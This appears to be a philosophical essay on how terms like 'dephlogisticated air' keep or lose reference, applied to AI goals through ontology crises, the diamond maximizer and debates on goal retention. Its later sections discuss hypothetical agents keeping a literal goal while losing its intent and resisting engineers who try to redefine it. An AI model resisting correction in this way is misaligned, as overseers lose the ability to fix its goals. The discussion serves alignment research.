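In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed the causal theory of reference, which gives descriptions a much smaller role. Somebody names a thing or a substance in its presence, other people learn the word from the first users, and it keeps referring to whatever they named, even if everything they believed about it was wrong. Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, illustrates this with an imaginary planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but is a different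 chemical, "XYZ". Nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart in 1750, but Putnam argues that "water" already referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. On his view, a traveller from Earth who wanted water in 1750 and filled his flask on Twin Earth didn't get what he wanted, even if he never found out.

According to the causal theory, if "dephlogisticated air" named the kind of gas in Priestley's apparatus, the term referred to oxygen all along, and the chemist's jar was full of it. His beliefs about phlogiston made him wrong about the gas, but he could still refer to it, just as a surveyor who is wrong about the height of Everest can still refer to the mountain.

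Without any descriptions, however, the causal theory lets terms refer too easily. Suppose that Stahl had pointed at a burning log and said, "Phlogiston is whatever is responsible for that." Oxygen takes part in the burning of every ordinary log, so "phlogiston" would have referred to oxygen. Phlogiston theory would then have been about a real substance, and "dephlogisticated air" would have meant air with its oxygen removed, which puts candles out. Defenders of the causal theory can reply that Stahl specified a substance that leaves the log, and that there isn't one. People often name things by describing what they do, but such descriptions can fail to pick anything out. Kitcher notes that astronomers named Neptune as the planet responsible for disturbances in the orbit of Uranus. Le Verrier, who had helped to predict Neptune, later named Vulcan in much the same way, but no planet fitted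 the description.

People who name a kind by pointing to a sample have to specify which of the sample's kinds they mean. A sample of oxygen, for example, is also a sample of a gas, an element and a colourless fluid. Philosophers call this the "qua problem", from the Latin for "as". LaPorte, in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, replies that a naming ceremony normally includes a little description. When Henry Fairfield Osborn published the name *Tyrannosaurus rex* in 1905, he said that it named the species to which a certain fossil belonged. The fossil also belonged to the dinosaurs and the animals, but neither group is a species, so the name can't have applied to either.

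The same reply works for Priestley up to a point. "The kind of air in this vessel" rules out water and the red calx, which contain oxygen but aren't airs. It doesn't clearly rule out ozone, which nobody identified until the nineteenth century. Ozone is poisonous and consists only of oxygen, but its molecules have three atoms instead of the two in ordinary oxygen. Whether a jar of ozone holds the same "kind of air" depends on whether kinds of air are distinguished by element or by molecule, and Priestley had no reason to choose. LaPorte accepts that some indeterminacy remains, and he holds that a theory of reference should recognise as much indeterminacy as the language has.

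### Two candidates for one word

Hartry Field's proposal of 1973 was designed for cases in which a word has two good candidates. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field argued that there is sometimes no fact about which of two things a term refers to, and that we should then regard it as "partially referring" to both. His example is "mass" as Newton's followers used it. In Einstein's theory, a body has a rest mass $m_0$, which is the same at every speed, and a relativistic mass $m$, which grows with its speed $v$:

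$$m = \frac{m_0}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

Here $c$ is the speed of light. Newtonians believed that momentum equals mass times velocity, which is true of relativistic mass. They also believed that a body's mass doesn't depend on its speed, which is true of rest mass. At the Earth's orbital speed of 30 kilometres per second, the two masses differ by about five parts in a billion, so no Newtonian needed to choose between them.

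In a passage quoted in *Meaning spaces*, Kuhn had used the same example to argue that Newton's and Einstein's words have different referents. Field's account preserves more of what Newtonians said. It counts a sentence as true if it is true for both candidate referents, rest mass and relativistic mass, and false if it is false for both. "A cannonball has more mass than a musket ball" is true either way at ordinary speeds. Problems arise only when the answer depends on which candidate is used. For example, a physicist might want to speed up an electron without changing its mass. Speeding it up leaves its rest mass unchanged but increases its relativistic mass, so on Field's account there is no fact about whether she has succeeded.

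Lewis's rule is stricter, because it treats a term with two equally good candidates as referring to nothing. For goals, Field's rule seems the better guide, because most of what people wanted to do with masses before Einstein gave the same result for both quantities. Field's rule helps less with the chemist and his jar. A term can refer partly to ordinary oxygen and partly to ozone, but it is hard to see how it could refer partly to oxygen and partly to nothing.

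### Different uses, different referents

Kitcher thinks the accounts so far run into trouble because they look for one answer that covers every use of "dephlogisticated air". He compares the term to the name of an imaginary millionairess, Eustacia Evergreen, who hires an impostor to live her public life. The impostor's new neighbours had often talked about Eustacia before they met the impostor. A neighbour who promises to introduce a guest to the famous Eustacia Evergreen is referring to the millionairess, but another who reports that Eustacia has invited them to go skiing is referring to the impostor.

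Kitcher holds that each use of a word refers to whatever plays the right part in the best explanation of why the speaker produced it. After breathing the new gas, Priestley wrote that his breast felt "peculiarly light and easy". He wrote this because he had inhaled oxygen, so here "dephlogisticated air" refers to oxygen. He also concluded that the gas left after heating the red calx must be dephlogisticated air, because he thought the mercury had taken up phlogiston. That reasoning rests on Stahl's definition, so here the term refers to nothing. Kitcher calls the set of events that normally lie behind a community's uses of a word its "reference potential". As long as chemists believed that removing phlogiston from air yields the same gas as heating the calx, they had no reason to distinguish the two uses.

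Priestley could not have avoided the problem by being more careful. Kitcher imagines him giving the gas a new name, "oxygen", rather than using an old one. If Priestley then heats more calx and calls the second sample "oxygen" too, he assumes that the process always yields the same gas. To avoid that assumption, he would need a new name for every sample.

On this account, Priestley had two aims that he could have expressed in the same words. Before he had the gas, he tried to remove phlogiston from air, which nobody could have done. Afterwards, he wanted more of what he had breathed, and he knew how to get it.

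Kitcher decides between readings by a "principle of humanity", taken from Richard Grandy, under which an interpreter should attribute to the speaker a pattern of beliefs and desires as similar to the interpreter's own as possible. Critics object that this reads later science back into the past. We sort Priestley's sentences into those about oxygen and those about nothing because we know about oxygen. Priestley would have given either description of what he meant, and wouldn't have noticed that he was switching between them. Appealing to the physical causes of his remarks doesn't help much, since the qua problem then returns. One could ask instead what he would have said if someone had explained modern chemistry to him, but it isn't clear why that answer should fix what he meant at the time.

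A defender can answer part of this. Oxygen kept Priestley's mice alive whether or not anybody knew about it, and historians who cite it to explain his report are using modern knowledge to find out what he was talking about, without attributing modern beliefs to him. This works best for reports of particular experiments. A goal is often a standing instruction that isn't tied to any particular sample of gas, and "produce dephlogisticated air" might be explained equally well by Stahl's definition or by Priestley's gas. Kitcher concedes that some uses can't be settled for this reason. He thinks we can still list the candidates, which is enough for comparing two theories but not for telling an assistant what to make.

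Another option is to separate what a word refers to from what a speaker uses it to refer to, as Kripke did. Someone who sees Smith in the distance and mistakes him for Jones can say something about Smith while using Jones's name. Similarly, "dephlogisticated air" might be an empty term that Priestley used to talk about oxygen. This view is attractive for someone trying to carry out another person's wishes, because what the person wanted usually matters more than what their words literally refer to.

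The accounts differ most clearly when we compare Priestley, who has just breathed the gas and says he wants more dephlogisticated air, with an assistant who has never seen the gas and has only a written order to produce some.

| Account | Does oxygen give Priestley what he asked for? | Does it meet the written order? |
|---|---|---|
| Only an exact fit counts | No, and nothing could | No, and nothing could |
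| A near fit counts | Yes, if oxygen is near enough | Yes, if oxygen is near enough |
| Meaning comes from the whole theory | The new chemistry can't express the request | The new chemistry can't express the order |
| The name comes from a sample | Yes | Yes, if the word goes back to Priestley's sample |
| Each use has its own referent | Yes | Undecided, unless the context shows which use it is |

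Some goals framed in terms of phlogiston survive even if the word refers to nothing. Phlogiston theorists ranked metals by how easily they burned and described one metal as "richer in phlogiston" than another. Kitcher suggests that this phrase picked out a real relation, which we would describe as a greater affinity for oxygen. A chemist who wanted a metal richer in phlogiston than copper could therefore have found one, although no metal contains phlogiston. Ladyman (2011), in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism*, argues more generally that phlogiston theory got some of the world's causal structure right. He thinks some of its central terms can be regarded as referring, but that whether they refer isn't the most important question about the theory. A goal that depends only on the right ranking or pattern of causes can survive without the substance that was supposed to explain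 it.

### Open texture and the two kinds of jade

In some cases there may be nothing further to find out about what people meant. In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" for the fact that a word can be clear in every case anyone has met and still leave an unforeseen case undecided. He imagined a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. Open texture differs from ordinary vagueness because people who use "gold" confidently may have no idea that a borderline case is possible, whereas we already know that some piles of sand are borderline heaps. CERN's gold nuclei are a real example, since no alchemist had ever needed to decide whether a bare nucleus counted as gold.

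LaPorte argues that such cases are common in science. He thinks scientists often discover that past usage hadn't settled what a word like "mammal" or "water" referred to, and then settle it by refining the word's meaning. On the usual version of the causal theory, they instead discover what the word referred to all along. When naturalists encountered the platypus, which lays eggs, they could have concluded either that some mammals lay eggs or that the platypus wasn't a mammal, without being wrong about what "mammal" had meant before.

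His best-known example is jade. Levy (2004), in a review also titled *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, summarises the dispute over its history. According to Putnam, Chinese speakers had always applied their word to both nephrite and jadeite, so it referred to both from the start. LaPorte disagrees. Chinese craftsmen had worked nephrite for thousands of years before they encountered jadeite, and knew it so well that they saw at once that the new stone was different. After a period of debate and uncertainty, they extended the word to cover jadeite.

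If LaPorte has the history right, the craftsmen were in the position of the traveller on Twin Earth. They had a name for a familiar substance, and they met another that resembled it but had a different composition. On Putnam's theory, they would have been wrong to use the old name for the new substance. LaPorte thinks they could correctly have either extended the name or refused to, and that the same goes for "water" and XYZ. Gem dealers have done both with other stones. "Topaz" originally applied only to a yellow stone, and people extended it to blue stones with basically the same structure. They kept "ruby" for red stones, although stones of other colours have the same structure.

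Levy isn't convinced by the jade example. The Chinese distinguish the two minerals at least some of the time, and he suggests that calling both "jade" may be no more significant than calling koalas "bears". How customers behaved would be better evidence than the word they used. A zoo that ordered a bear would send back a koala, so it would help to know whether people who ordered jade sent back jadeite. Longy, in *Do we need two notions of natural kind to account for the history of "jade"?*, also rejects LaPorte's analysis. She argues that "jade" behaved like the name of a single natural kind until the 1860s, and that we need to distinguish the kinds that matter in science from those that matter in common use, which would allow jade to be one kind for a carver and two for a chemist.

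Suppose that a nobleman ordered a jade seal before anyone in China had seen jadeite, and that the carver eventually delivered one in the new stone. LaPorte's view has the uncomfortable consequence that there was no fact about whether the seal met the original order. The craftsmen's later decision supplied a rule, but the nobleman hadn't agreed to it and might have wanted a different one. An agent in the carver's place couldn't settle this by studying the two minerals further. It would have to decide for itself or ask the person who had set the goal.

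Some decisions would still be wrong, since a nephrite seal would have met the order throughout and a wooden one never would have. Levy stresses that on LaPorte's view most classifications are still plainly wrong, so biologists might have gone on calling whales fish but could not correctly have called them rodents. Some open questions also don't need an answer. A reviewer of LaPorte's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that concepts tend to become more precise over time, and sees no benefit in persuading the public that birds are dinosaurs.

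### Hesperus and Phosphorus

Hesperus and Phosphorus, the Greek names for the Evening Star and the Morning Star, both refer to Venus. Philosophers can still disagree about whether someone who wants to see Hesperus has the same goal as someone who wants to see Phosphorus.

The argument that they have the same goal starts from what would satisfy them. The object each wants to see is the same. Kripke argued that if two names refer to one thing, the identity holds necessarily, so there is no possible situation in which somebody sees Hesperus without seeing Phosphorus. A utility function over possible situations therefore can't reward one sighting and not the other. The woman may not know that she has seen Phosphorus, but people often get what they want without knowing it.

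The argument for two goals is that they explain different behavior. Frege pointed out that someone can learn something from "Hesperus is Phosphorus" but not from "Hesperus is Hesperus". A person who hasn't learned that they are the same can rationally want to see one without wanting to see the other. The woman looks west after sunset, while the man gets up before dawn and looks east. Saying only that they both want to see Venus doesn't explain this difference.

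We can apply a distinction that Lewis draws for theoretical terms. Suppose the woman understands "Hesperus" as "the brightest star in the western sky after sunset". Her goal could then be to see Venus, the object this description actually picks out, or to see whatever fits the description, which might be another planet in a different solar system. The man's goal can be read in the same two ways. They have one goal on the first reading and two on the second, though in our world both goals happen to require seeing the same planet.

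Before an agent discovers that Hesperus is Phosphorus, it is safer to treat seeing Hesperus and seeing Phosphorus as two goals. An agent that believes they are different stars will plan for each separately, give each plan its own chance of success, and possibly spend resources on both. Venus appears in the evening for months and then in the morning for months, so a man who wants to see Phosphorus during an evening period will think he has to wait. When he learns that Hesperus is Phosphorus, he can go outside and see it the same night. He may also realise that he achieved his goal years ago, when he looked at what he thought was a different star.

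What he does next is evidence about what he wanted. If he loses interest in getting up early, he probably just wanted to see the planet. If he still sets out before dawn, he wanted to see it in the morning sky, and the discovery hasn't merged his goal with the woman's. He may also have to think about which he wants, because before the discovery he had no reason to distinguish seeing the planet from seeing it at dawn. In that case his goal had an open texture of its own, and the discovery didn't show which of the two he had always wanted.

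Agreeing on what the terms refer to also doesn't settle how much the merged goal is worth. Suppose an observatory's utility function assigns 3 to a photograph of Hesperus and 2 to a photograph of Phosphorus. Once the observatory learns that both names refer to Venus, one photograph of Venus might be worth 5, because it satisfies both entries. It might instead be worth 3, if the entries were two estimates of the same value and the observatory trusts the higher one. The right number depends on why the observatory wanted each photograph, which a list of names and scores doesn't record.

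Scientists sometimes reverse a merger. LaPorte used "Brontosaurus" and "Apatosaurus" as an example of two names for one genus of dinosaur, and a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews repeated the example without objection. In 2015 the palaeontologist Emanuel Tschopp and his colleagues compared skeletons in detail and argued that the names refer to two genera. If a museum had wanted a specimen of each and had combined them into one entry on its list, it would have needed its old records to recover the original goal.

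## Thought experiments about machines, and the dispute over goal retention

The museum that had merged two dinosaurs on its list could consult its old records, but a machine may have nothing to consult except the objective its designers wrote. People who study AI have invented several cases to work out what a machine would do in that situation. These cases can show what a goal leaves open, though not how a real machine behaves. Most of the examples in the dispute about whether a capable agent would keep its final goal also come from them.

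### Souls and physical quantities

Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, imagines an AI programmed to maximize the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first the AI encourages compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of humans and their consciousness, and discovers that souls do not exist. Tegmark leaves open what happens next.

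Tegmark challenges the argument for goal retention. An AI has reason both to keep its goal and to improve its model of the world, and Tegmark thinks these conflict, because the AI may learn from a better model that its goal was "misguided, meaningless or even undefined". The goal is unattainable if sentences about souls are false, but undefined if they are neither true nor false. Neither finding gives the machine a new goal, and neither may even change what it does unless its understanding is complete. Like the agent that wants only perpetual motion, a machine that still saw a one-in-a-million chance that souls exist would keep trying to increase church attendance.

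A missionary who loses his faith may find that he still cares about compassion. The machine promoted compassion only to get souls into heaven, so without that goal it has no reason to continue.

Tegmark describes a second way to lose a goal. Evolution shaped us to pass on our genes, but we kept using contraceptives after we understood this, without any sense of betrayal. He suggests that an AI that came to understand itself might find its programmed goal equally banal and look for loopholes in it. But people who use contraceptives aren't giving up a final goal of their own. Tegmark says that we feel loyal to our emotional preferences, not to the genetic goal behind them. The comparison shows that an agent may never adopt its designer's purpose, which is a serious worry about building AI, but it isn't evidence that agents drop goals they already have.

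More broadly, he argues that a truly well-defined final goal would specify how every particle in the universe should be arranged at the end of time, but physicists don't know whether time has an end. More than a googolplex of arrangements are possible, most of them without stars, planets or people, and nobody can say how good those are. He concludes that, of the goals we could program today, only those stated purely in physical quantities, such as energy or entropy, are guaranteed to stay well defined as we make new discoveries, and that we have no reason to think any of these desirable. Maximum entropy, leaving gravity aside, means a uniform universe in which nothing happens. Maximizing the amount of consciousness might favour ten billion people in unbearable pain over nine billion happy ones.

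Newtonian mass has two successors in Einstein's theory, which gives reason to doubt that physical quantities come with such a guarantee. Some of Tegmark's examples also aren't purely physical. One is the fraction of the universe's matter that is in the form of human beings, but physics has no rule for when a cluster of cells, or a body on life support, counts as a human being. His other claim is more plausible. Stating a goal in the terms of physics probably does make it last longer, but it also tends to leave out whatever made the goal worth having.

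### The diamond maximizer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since about 2000, invented a machine whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. He wanted to study ontology identification without also having to describe human values, and diamond seems easy to define. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. (Even this isn't perfect. The central atom in a molecule of neopentane, a flammable gas, also has four carbon neighbours.)

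A programmer must find "carbon" inside the machine's model, which may look to her like meaningless ones and zeros. She must also say what carbon is, even though physics may still be incomplete. Yudkowsky starts with the physics because it is simpler to state exactly.

He builds on AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI's hypotheses are all the computer programs that could turn its actions into its observations. It gives simpler programs more weight, adjusts the weights as evidence comes in, and takes whichever action has the highest expected reward. No physical computer could run it. The reward is a signal that arrives with AIXI's other inputs, so AIXI doesn't need to know what the world contains. To make it maximize diamonds, the programmer would have to read the amount of diamond off the working memory of any program that predicts well, and she has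 no general way to do that. She could reward it for camera images of diamonds, but then it would arrange to see such images instead of making diamonds.

Yudkowsky therefore proposes a variant, AIXI-atomic, that considers only simulated universes of up to 10¹⁰⁰ classical atoms. These universes follow physics as people understood it around 1910, before they knew about nuclei. In each simulation, a carbon atom is an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects. This rule is unambiguous and applies to every universe the machine can consider.

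Then the machine observes nuclear and quantum effects, and none of its hypotheses describes a universe like ours. Yudkowsky thinks the simplest remaining hypothesis would be that the universe is made of classical atoms and contains an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the machine's camera. The machine would take our world for a simulation and try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside it. Yudkowsky says it isn't obvious what that would lead the machine to do in ours.

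Letting the machine believe in nuclei doesn't fix this. Suppose it can consider every kind of physics, but its utility function returns 0 for any universe in which it can't find type-6 objects. The machine soon becomes almost certain from the evidence that it lives in such a universe. Every action scores 0 there, so that possibility doesn't affect its choice. It chooses entirely by what would happen in the very unlikely worlds that have fundamental carbon atoms and still produce the same evidence. Yudkowsky points out that a machine that gives quark universes no probability and a machine that gives them all the same utility will behave identically.

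Both machines have kept their utility functions, as the argument for goal retention predicts, and both would presumably resist an engineer who tried to redefine type 6 as a nucleus with six protons. The engineer would still think her project had failed completely. An agent can therefore retain the rule it was given while losing everything its author meant by it.

A realistic machine would probably not store its goal at a single level of description. It would use a model of wings to design an aircraft and a model of atoms to do chemistry, so it might keep the goal of "hard sparkly stuff" while it revised its model of what the stuff consists of. Yudkowsky agrees that this looks promising, but when he wrote, nobody had a mathematical theory of how such a layered model should update. He also expects real machines to have problems long before they discover new physics. For example, a machine that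 reorganises its model to save computing power may move "carbon" to a place where the programmer's function no longer finds it.

### Isotopes and chimpanzees

If the machine decides, as its designers hoped, that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons, it still has to decide whether the number of neutrons matters. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons. The second most common form, carbon-13, makes up about 1% of natural carbon. Yudkowsky's example of an exception is carbon-14, which has eight neutrons and which he mistakenly calls the second most common form. Carbon-14 exists only in traces and is radioactive, so a diamond made of it would slowly turn into nitrogen.

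The programmers wrote the old count before anyone had distinguished isotopes, so either definition of carbon, "six protons" or "six protons and six neutrons", would have matched it. A jeweller can ignore the difference because his customers do. The machine's goal is diamond for its own sake, so it has no customers or further purpose that would favour one definition over the other.

Yudkowsky compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone who has met only human beings and rocks can sort everything into persons and non-persons. Then she meets chimpanzees, which plan and show empathy but have smaller frontal cortexes and no recursive language. She may know all the facts about their brains and still have to decide how much to care about chimpanzees. Once she has learned that minds have parts, any rule she adopts for valuing combinations of parts will determine how much she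 values chimpanzees, even if she didn't consider them when adopting it.

The comparison makes the isotope question seem less like a quibble over words. A person thinking about chimpanzees can reason from her views about pain, friendship, and what she owes to infants and people with dementia, even if those views conflict. The diamond machine's utility function only counts atoms and gives it no such views to reason from, so the human case is a poor guide to how the machine would choose.

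### Rescuing a utility function

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky proposes a default for cases like these. He says that when something we value turns out to consist of something else, we should start by valuing the second thing as we valued the first. He presents this as advice about what to value, not as a prediction that every agent will follow it.

A thought experiment on Arbital describes a species that values warmth for its own sake. Its scientists discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some members of the species despair, because nothing in the universe is warm at the most basic level. Others notice that warm water is as warm as ever and that they have just learned what its warmth is. Arbital argues that when the despairing members say "There is really no such thing as heat", they are making a value judgement that sounds like physics, namely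 that only a basic, indivisible heat would be worth having.

The rule isn't enough on its own when the old category covered several things. If the species had also valued the "heat" of chili peppers, it might keep two kinds of valuable warmth or decide that peppers had never belonged in the category. The science doesn't obviously settle this, because capsaicin, the substance that makes chilies hot, acts on the same nerve receptor as scalding water. Peppers and fires therefore have something real in common, even though fast-moving particles explain only the fire's heat.

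Arbital acknowledges that consistency alone can't settle how a confused agent should resolve its confusion. The agent might come to value the motion of particles, or it might stop caring about warmth altogether. Both outcomes are stable, and an agent in either state would see no reason to move to the other. The case for rescue is an appeal to people who are still undecided to consider whether they really want to end up valuing nothing.

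Yudkowsky's default would suit the diamond machine well if somebody built it in from the start. Presenting it to AIXI-atomic as an argument would have no effect, because AIXI-atomic isn't confused. The default helps Tegmark's machine even less, because souls in his story, unlike warmth, turn out not to consist of anything. A designer could tell the machine to treat minds as souls, but it would still need a substitute for heaven, and by then she would be choosing a new goal for it, perhaps a better one.

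### How much damage a crisis could do

Stuart Armstrong, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, considered what might happen when an AI moves to a new ontology and its goal doesn't carry over intact, and he ranked the possible outcomes by danger. His example is an agent that wants to maximize pleasure over time and then learns about relativity. Its goal doesn't specify whose clock to use. At 99% of the speed of light, an hour of happiness by a traveller's watch lasts about seven hours by a clock on Earth. An agent that used the clock on Earth might launch happy people into space at enormous speed, while one that used each person's own watch might forbid them to move.

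| What happens to the agent | Armstrong's comment | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| It can't understand the world at all | Very unlikely | None |
| Its goal is scrambled and it can't affect how well it does | Likelihood uncertain | Low |
| Its goal is scrambled but it can still pursue it | People may notice the change | Very high |
| Its goal resembles the old one with a lot of noise | People will find the change hard to detect | Maximal |
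| Its goal resembles the old one with a little noise | Some precautions may still work | High |

Armstrong thinks a badly distorted goal is most dangerous when it still looks like the original, because nobody will intervene, so the danger doesn't simply grow with the distortion. This seems sensible, although the whole ranking rests on his judgement and he gives no probabilities beyond "very unlikely".

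Readers disputed the reassuring rows of his table. They argued that an agent that can't see how to affect its score might gather resources in case a way turns up. Its parts might also keep working after its main goal no longer guides it, so that a routine for managing memory ends up controlling the machine. Another reader pointed out that an AI which defines its beliefs and its goal in the same fixed ontology can never leave that ontology, and will explain everything it sees in the old terms. AIXI-atomic does this, and the table has no row for it because its goal is neither scrambled nor noisy.

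### Does a capable agent have to reinterpret its goal?

Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Together with goal retention, it suggests that a machine that starts out wanting paperclips will still want them after it becomes far more intelligent than humans. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argued in 2020 that this is a mistake, because an agent's goals depend on its understanding of the world.

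Totschnig first argues that no goal is ever completely well defined. Suppose a machine maximizes paperclips until no paper or people remain. The bent wires it makes after that may not be paperclips, and a machine that thought they weren't would have reason to stop much sooner. Specifying the alloy, shape and tolerances instead would not fix the goal's meaning, he argues, because technical terms depend on other technical terms, and ultimately on theories that may be wrong. The metre, for example, is defined in terms of light, a vacuum and the second. He concludes that an agent that keeps learning and reinterpreting its goal is, in effect, deciding for itself what the goal will be.

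Defenders of goal retention can reply that reinterpreting a goal isn't abandoning it. An executor who reads "my horseless carriage" in an old will and hands over the car is carrying out the will. Totschnig expects this reply and doesn't find it very reassuring, since the wording could stay the same while the machine did something nobody foresaw. His objection is reasonable, particularly for cases like the isotopes, where the old goal doesn't determine the answer. But a machine can surprise its programmers without being self-directed. Chess programs regularly make moves their programmers couldn't have predicted, and those moves still serve the goal of winning.

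An agent can also learn without reinterpreting its goals. In the second version of Yudkowsky's story, the machine learns all about nuclei, gives them a score of 0 and continues as before. Totschnig could answer that nobody would build a general intelligence with such a rigid utility function. That may be right, but it is a prediction about engineering, and his argument was supposed to follow from what goals are.

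Totschnig's second argument, which he calls incontrovertible, is that a general intelligence would pursue only goals that seemed valid to it, because it would understand that a goal gets its force from some value the goal serves. It would therefore drop an arbitrary goal such as making paperclips. The weakness in this argument is that a machine could know everything philosophers have written about what makes goals valid and still have no desire to pursue valid ones. Totschnig assumes that it would have this desire, which is most of what he needs to prove.

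He infers from his conclusion that we needn't fear a paperclip maximizer, but also that we can't hope for a superhuman machine that stays under our control. The first claim doesn't follow. If we can't predict what worldview a machine will develop, we can't rule out one in which maximizing paperclips, or another goal just as bad for us, seems perfectly valid.

A self-published essay from a project called Axionic Alignment, *Conditionalism & Goal Interpretation* (2025), goes further and calls the idea of a fixed goal "ill-defined". It argues that goals apply to an agent's model of the world rather than to the world directly, so when the model changes, the goal needs a new interpretation, which its old wording doesn't supply. Its example is the goal of curing cancer, which it says people in 1950 treated as a single disease. Biologists now recognise hundreds of cancers, and the essay claims that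 the meaning of "cure" has fragmented as a result.

The cancer example is weak. Doctors in 1950 already distinguished leukaemia from solid tumours and were trying different drugs on the two. Finding that there are hundreds of cancers makes curing them all much harder, but curing a patient's leukaemia counts as success under both the old description and the new one.

The formal result that *Conditionalism & Goal Interpretation* reports is also much weaker than its headline. The result is that intelligence, learning and reflection don't *guarantee* fixed goals, so goals could still often stay fixed. The essay lists ways to get stable goals, such as giving the agent a privileged ontology or an outside source that fixes what its terms mean. It treats these as additions from outside the learning process, which is fair, but a designer who wanted a fixed goal could add them. By contrast, Armstrong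 argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. If he is right, such agents are possible, but the machines we actually build may still not keep the goals we gave them.

### From interpretation to ethics

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) tries to argue from interpretation to moral behaviour. His argument is more careful than Totschnig's, and he gives a numerical estimate of his confidence in it.

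Petersen begins by pointing out that "maximize paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips in a computer simulation. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the machine will have to learn what its goal is. This leads to what he calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine adjusts its final goal for a reason, the reason seems to reveal a deeper goal, which was the final one all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything.

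Petersen answers that an agent can fill in a vague goal by making its beliefs and aims fit together. Scrooge perhaps always wanted to be happy, but that goal gave him almost no direction until he worked out what happiness involved. Coherence can guide this process without being a goal itself. For example, a machine can't coherently both require and forbid clips under 20 nanometres, or plan to make clips out of a material it believes doesn't exist.

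He sees the same kind of reasoning in a design by Daniel Dewey for machines that learn what to value. The machine considers many candidate utility functions and scores a possible world $w$ by averaging over them:

$$V(w) = \sum_U P(U \mid w)\, U(w)$$

Here $P(U \mid w)$ is the probability that $U$ is the right utility function if $w$ is the actual world. This design could have helped Tegmark's machine. If the machine had given even a little weight to a function that values compassion for its own sake, that function would have determined its decisions once the number of souls became zero everywhere. But the machine needs a criterion for which utility function is "right", and Petersen admits that how to specify one is a mystery. The criterion would also have to be stated in some ontology, so it could fail in the same way as the goal it replaced.

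Coherence alone doesn't make anyone good. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. So he adds an argument about time, using a case from the philosophers Derek Parfit and Sharon Street. Hortense doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, so she books cheap surgery for next Tuesday with too little anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against her future self. Petersen infers that a coherent agent has to share its goals with its later selves. Software can copy and merge itself, so for a machine there is no sharp line between a later self and a descendant. All of them belong to one "teleological thread", a series of agents connected by a common goal.

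Petersen then traces the thread back to the machine's human designers. Because they come earlier in the same thread, the machine should interpret its goal in the light of theirs, and it will see that they wanted clips for holding paper. Even a mad designer would have inherited her aims from other people, and no sharp line separates one thread from another. The machine ends up looking for the most coherent combination of everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

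The backward step, from an agent to its designers, is the hardest to accept. An agent has reason to make its successors share its goal because their actions will help or harm it, but nothing the agent does now can improve what its designers did. It could treat their wishes as evidence about what its goal means, but only if it already wants to do what they meant. Tegmark's example of contraceptives suggests that it may not want to. A follower of Petersen could reply that programmers have intentions for an agent to respect, whereas evolution had none for us. That difference is real, but it matters only to an agent that cares about intentions.

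Petersen gives about a 30% chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical. He explains that each of his claims is plausible, but that they are much less likely to all be true together. For example, six independent steps, each with an 82% chance of being right, would give the same figure. He excludes machines whose goals are simple enough to program exactly, and says that we would still be in serious trouble if such machines are possible.

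### Changed goals and morally better ones

The mathematician Olle Häggström has defended goal retention. In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018), he examined four objections, including Tegmark's. He judged them "far from conclusive", but thought they gave reason for caution about predicting what an AI would want.

In a later paper, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) explains why reflection might leave a goal unchanged. He imagines a paperclip maximizer that considers whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. According to the argument for goal retention, it will nearly always keep its original goal, because it can compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips.

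The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips and change its goal. Häggström replied that a machine that did so would show that paperclips had never been its final goal. Its real goal must have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". But if every change of goal counts as proof of a deeper, unchanged goal, no behaviour could show that an agent had given up its final goal, and the claim that agents retain their final goals predicts nothing. Häggström concedes that his answer has "a bit of circularity to it", because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

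Like Bostrom and Omohundro, he allows some exceptions. A stronger machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer adopts conservation as its goal, and promise it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The maximizer would then rewrite its own goal for the sake of the paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) discusses other cases in which dealing with rivals gives an AI reason to do this. Needing to interpret a goal is separate from changing it, so evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the other. The maximizer changes its goal without any doubt about what a paperclip is, while AIXI-atomic had every reason to doubt what carbon was and never changed its goal.

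Häggström lists three further conditions for a machine's goals to change for the morally better, all of which philosophers dispute. There must be objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to discover them, and any such agent that knows them must act on them. Without the third, a machine whose only goal is to win at Go could work out that killing everyone breaks the Ten Commandments and disregard this because it has no bearing on its goal.

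If all three hold, Häggström accepts that most of his case for goal retention fails. He is sceptical that they do, but thinks we should give them some probability. Even if they hold, a moral machine might not be safe for us. If the true morality required maximizing pleasure, the machine would have a reason to replace human beings with whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure per kilogram.

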